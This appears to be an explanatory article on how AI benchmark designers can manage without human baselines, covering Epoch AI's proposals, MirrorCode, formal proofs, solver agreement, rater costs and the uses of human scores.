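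Epoch AI's staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, then asked models which step of the instruction manual first used each part. Top models scored around 40%. In informal trials, people seemed able to do the task in well under half an hour.

Instead of short tasks, a benchmark can use software projects that would take a person weeks, or a long series of card games in which players have to learn from experience. Length alone may not keep a test hard as models improve. On one test with very long inputs, Claude Mythos scored 80%, while earlier models had scored below 40%.

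Designers can make marking easier by using contests and journals where people already judge each other's work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the contestants' solutions. Epoch AI suggests that law reviews and short-story contests could judge AI work in the same way.

Benchmarks can test models that outperform experts by setting tasks that no person has done. FrontierMath: Open Problems, for instance, consists of unsolved mathematics problems whose solutions a program can check. Other benchmarks ask for the fastest program or the best-trained model, so AI can keep improving on them after it reaches the human score.

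Epoch AI is right that the classic recipe has become hard to follow. SuperGLUE reported the same difficulty in 2019 with a stricter version, which required tasks that ordinary people could learn in minutes. But Epoch AI's list leaves out changes to the scoring. Humanity's First Exam includes 228 short, easily marked text-only questions, and it separates the leading models by scoring them on consistency. However, most of the remaining errors involve images, so this method might not work for long on text alone.

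Artificial Analysis has moved in the direction Epoch AI recommends. Most of the nine tests in its current index require a model to complete a piece of work, such as changing a software project or preparing files for a client. The table describing the tests lists the number of tasks in each, the scoring method and whether models can use tools, but it has no column for human scores.

Some of the four features are harder to give up than others in a test of language understanding. A test about furniture parts mostly measures vision. Longer texts and answers that need a human judge keep the focus on language, but both make it more expensive to test people. Tasks that no expert can do raise a more basic problem, because a human baseline can no longer show that the tasks have answers.

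### Proving that a task is solvable without people

One substitute for a human baseline is to start from a known solution. For example, a designer can multiply six large primes and ask a model to recover them, knowing that an answer exists without anyone having to find it first.

MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with the testing organisation METR, uses this idea for software. The model has to rebuild an existing program from its documentation. It can run the original but can't see its source code. The original shows that such a program can exist, but not that anyone could rebuild it from what the model gets. Tom Adamczewski, the engineer who led the work, guesses that one of the tasks would take an experienced programmer several weeks, but calls this "extremely speculative". There is no human baseline, but a program can check whether the model's version behaves like the original.

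A program that checks answers can also grade problems that nobody has solved, but nobody knows whether such a problem is solvable until someone solves it. If a benchmark asks for a counterexample to a conjecture that is true, every model will fail, however capable it is, because no counterexample exists. Solving three of 20 open problems would be impressive, but nobody would know how many of the other 17 could be solved. Epoch AI accepts that such tests may not produce a meaningful accuracy score and treats each problem as a case study.

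In mathematics, a formal proof can show that a problem is solvable even when no person has solved it. Researchers write the proof in a language such as Lean, and a program checks every step. Kelly and colleagues mention formally verified, AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The human baseline on that problem had been zero, which would have suggested that it was too hard or badly posed. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question, because the program checks only the formal version.

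Designers can also look for agreement between solvers who work independently. Suppose three models each have a 60% chance of answering a four-choice question correctly, and their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. When all three agree, their answer is right 97% of the time. If all three have learned the same mistake on a tenth of the questions, unanimous answers are right only 65% of the time.

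Models share mistakes, as the audit of medical benchmarks suggested. Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern with pictures. On questions that five or more models failed, typically 80% of the failures had the same cause, even though the models came from eight companies. Agreement between a model and an expert, or between two quite different methods, is better evidence than agreement among several similar models.

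These substitutes work best when the answer doesn't depend on readers' judgement. When the right answer is what readers would infer, such as why a person stopped running for a bus or what a tenant would understand by "reasonable notice", no program or formal proof can check it, so researchers have to ask readers.

### Reasons to keep testing people

Some benchmarks make claims about people that only tests on people can support. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that people without training had to be able to solve each of the benchmark's 135 games, so the designers tested members of the general public. A program that solved every game would prove that the games had solutions, but not that untrained people could find them.

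Human scores also serve as thresholds for deciding whether to use a model. Suppose a company wants to know whether a model can do the first review of its leases. Three models score 95.1%, 95.4% and 95.6% on a test where the company's reviewers average 84%. The test doesn't help the company choose between the models, but it shows that all three are more accurate than the current reviewers on questions of this kind. Burnham also argues in the Epoch AI podcast that even a benchmark that models saturate on the day of its release is useful, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a number.

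If a mistake would be expensive, the company may set the threshold above the human average. For example, it may want a model that is right as often as its best reviewer, or as often as two reviewers who check each other's work. It would then have to measure how often that reviewer or pair is right.

Testing people on very long tasks can cost too much. If a software project takes three 40-hour weeks and a programmer earns $100 an hour, one attempt costs $12,000. Two attempts at each of 25 projects would cost $600,000. Designers could instead pay people to attempt a few randomly chosen projects and rely on known solutions for the rest. The sample would be too small for a precise human baseline, but it could reveal unclear instructions or documentation that leaves out something essential.

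Even a few raters can find most of the broken questions in a benchmark if the questions are short. Humanity's First Exam requires at least three of four raters to match the answer key. If each rater has a 90% chance of answering a sound question correctly, the question will pass about 95% of the time. A question with a wrong key will pass only about 0.4% of the time if each rater has a 10% chance of matching that key.

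If each rater has a 60% chance of answering a harder question correctly, the same rule will reject more than half of the sound questions. Designers could recruit experts, who would answer more questions correctly, or send the rejected questions to reviewers instead of deleting them.
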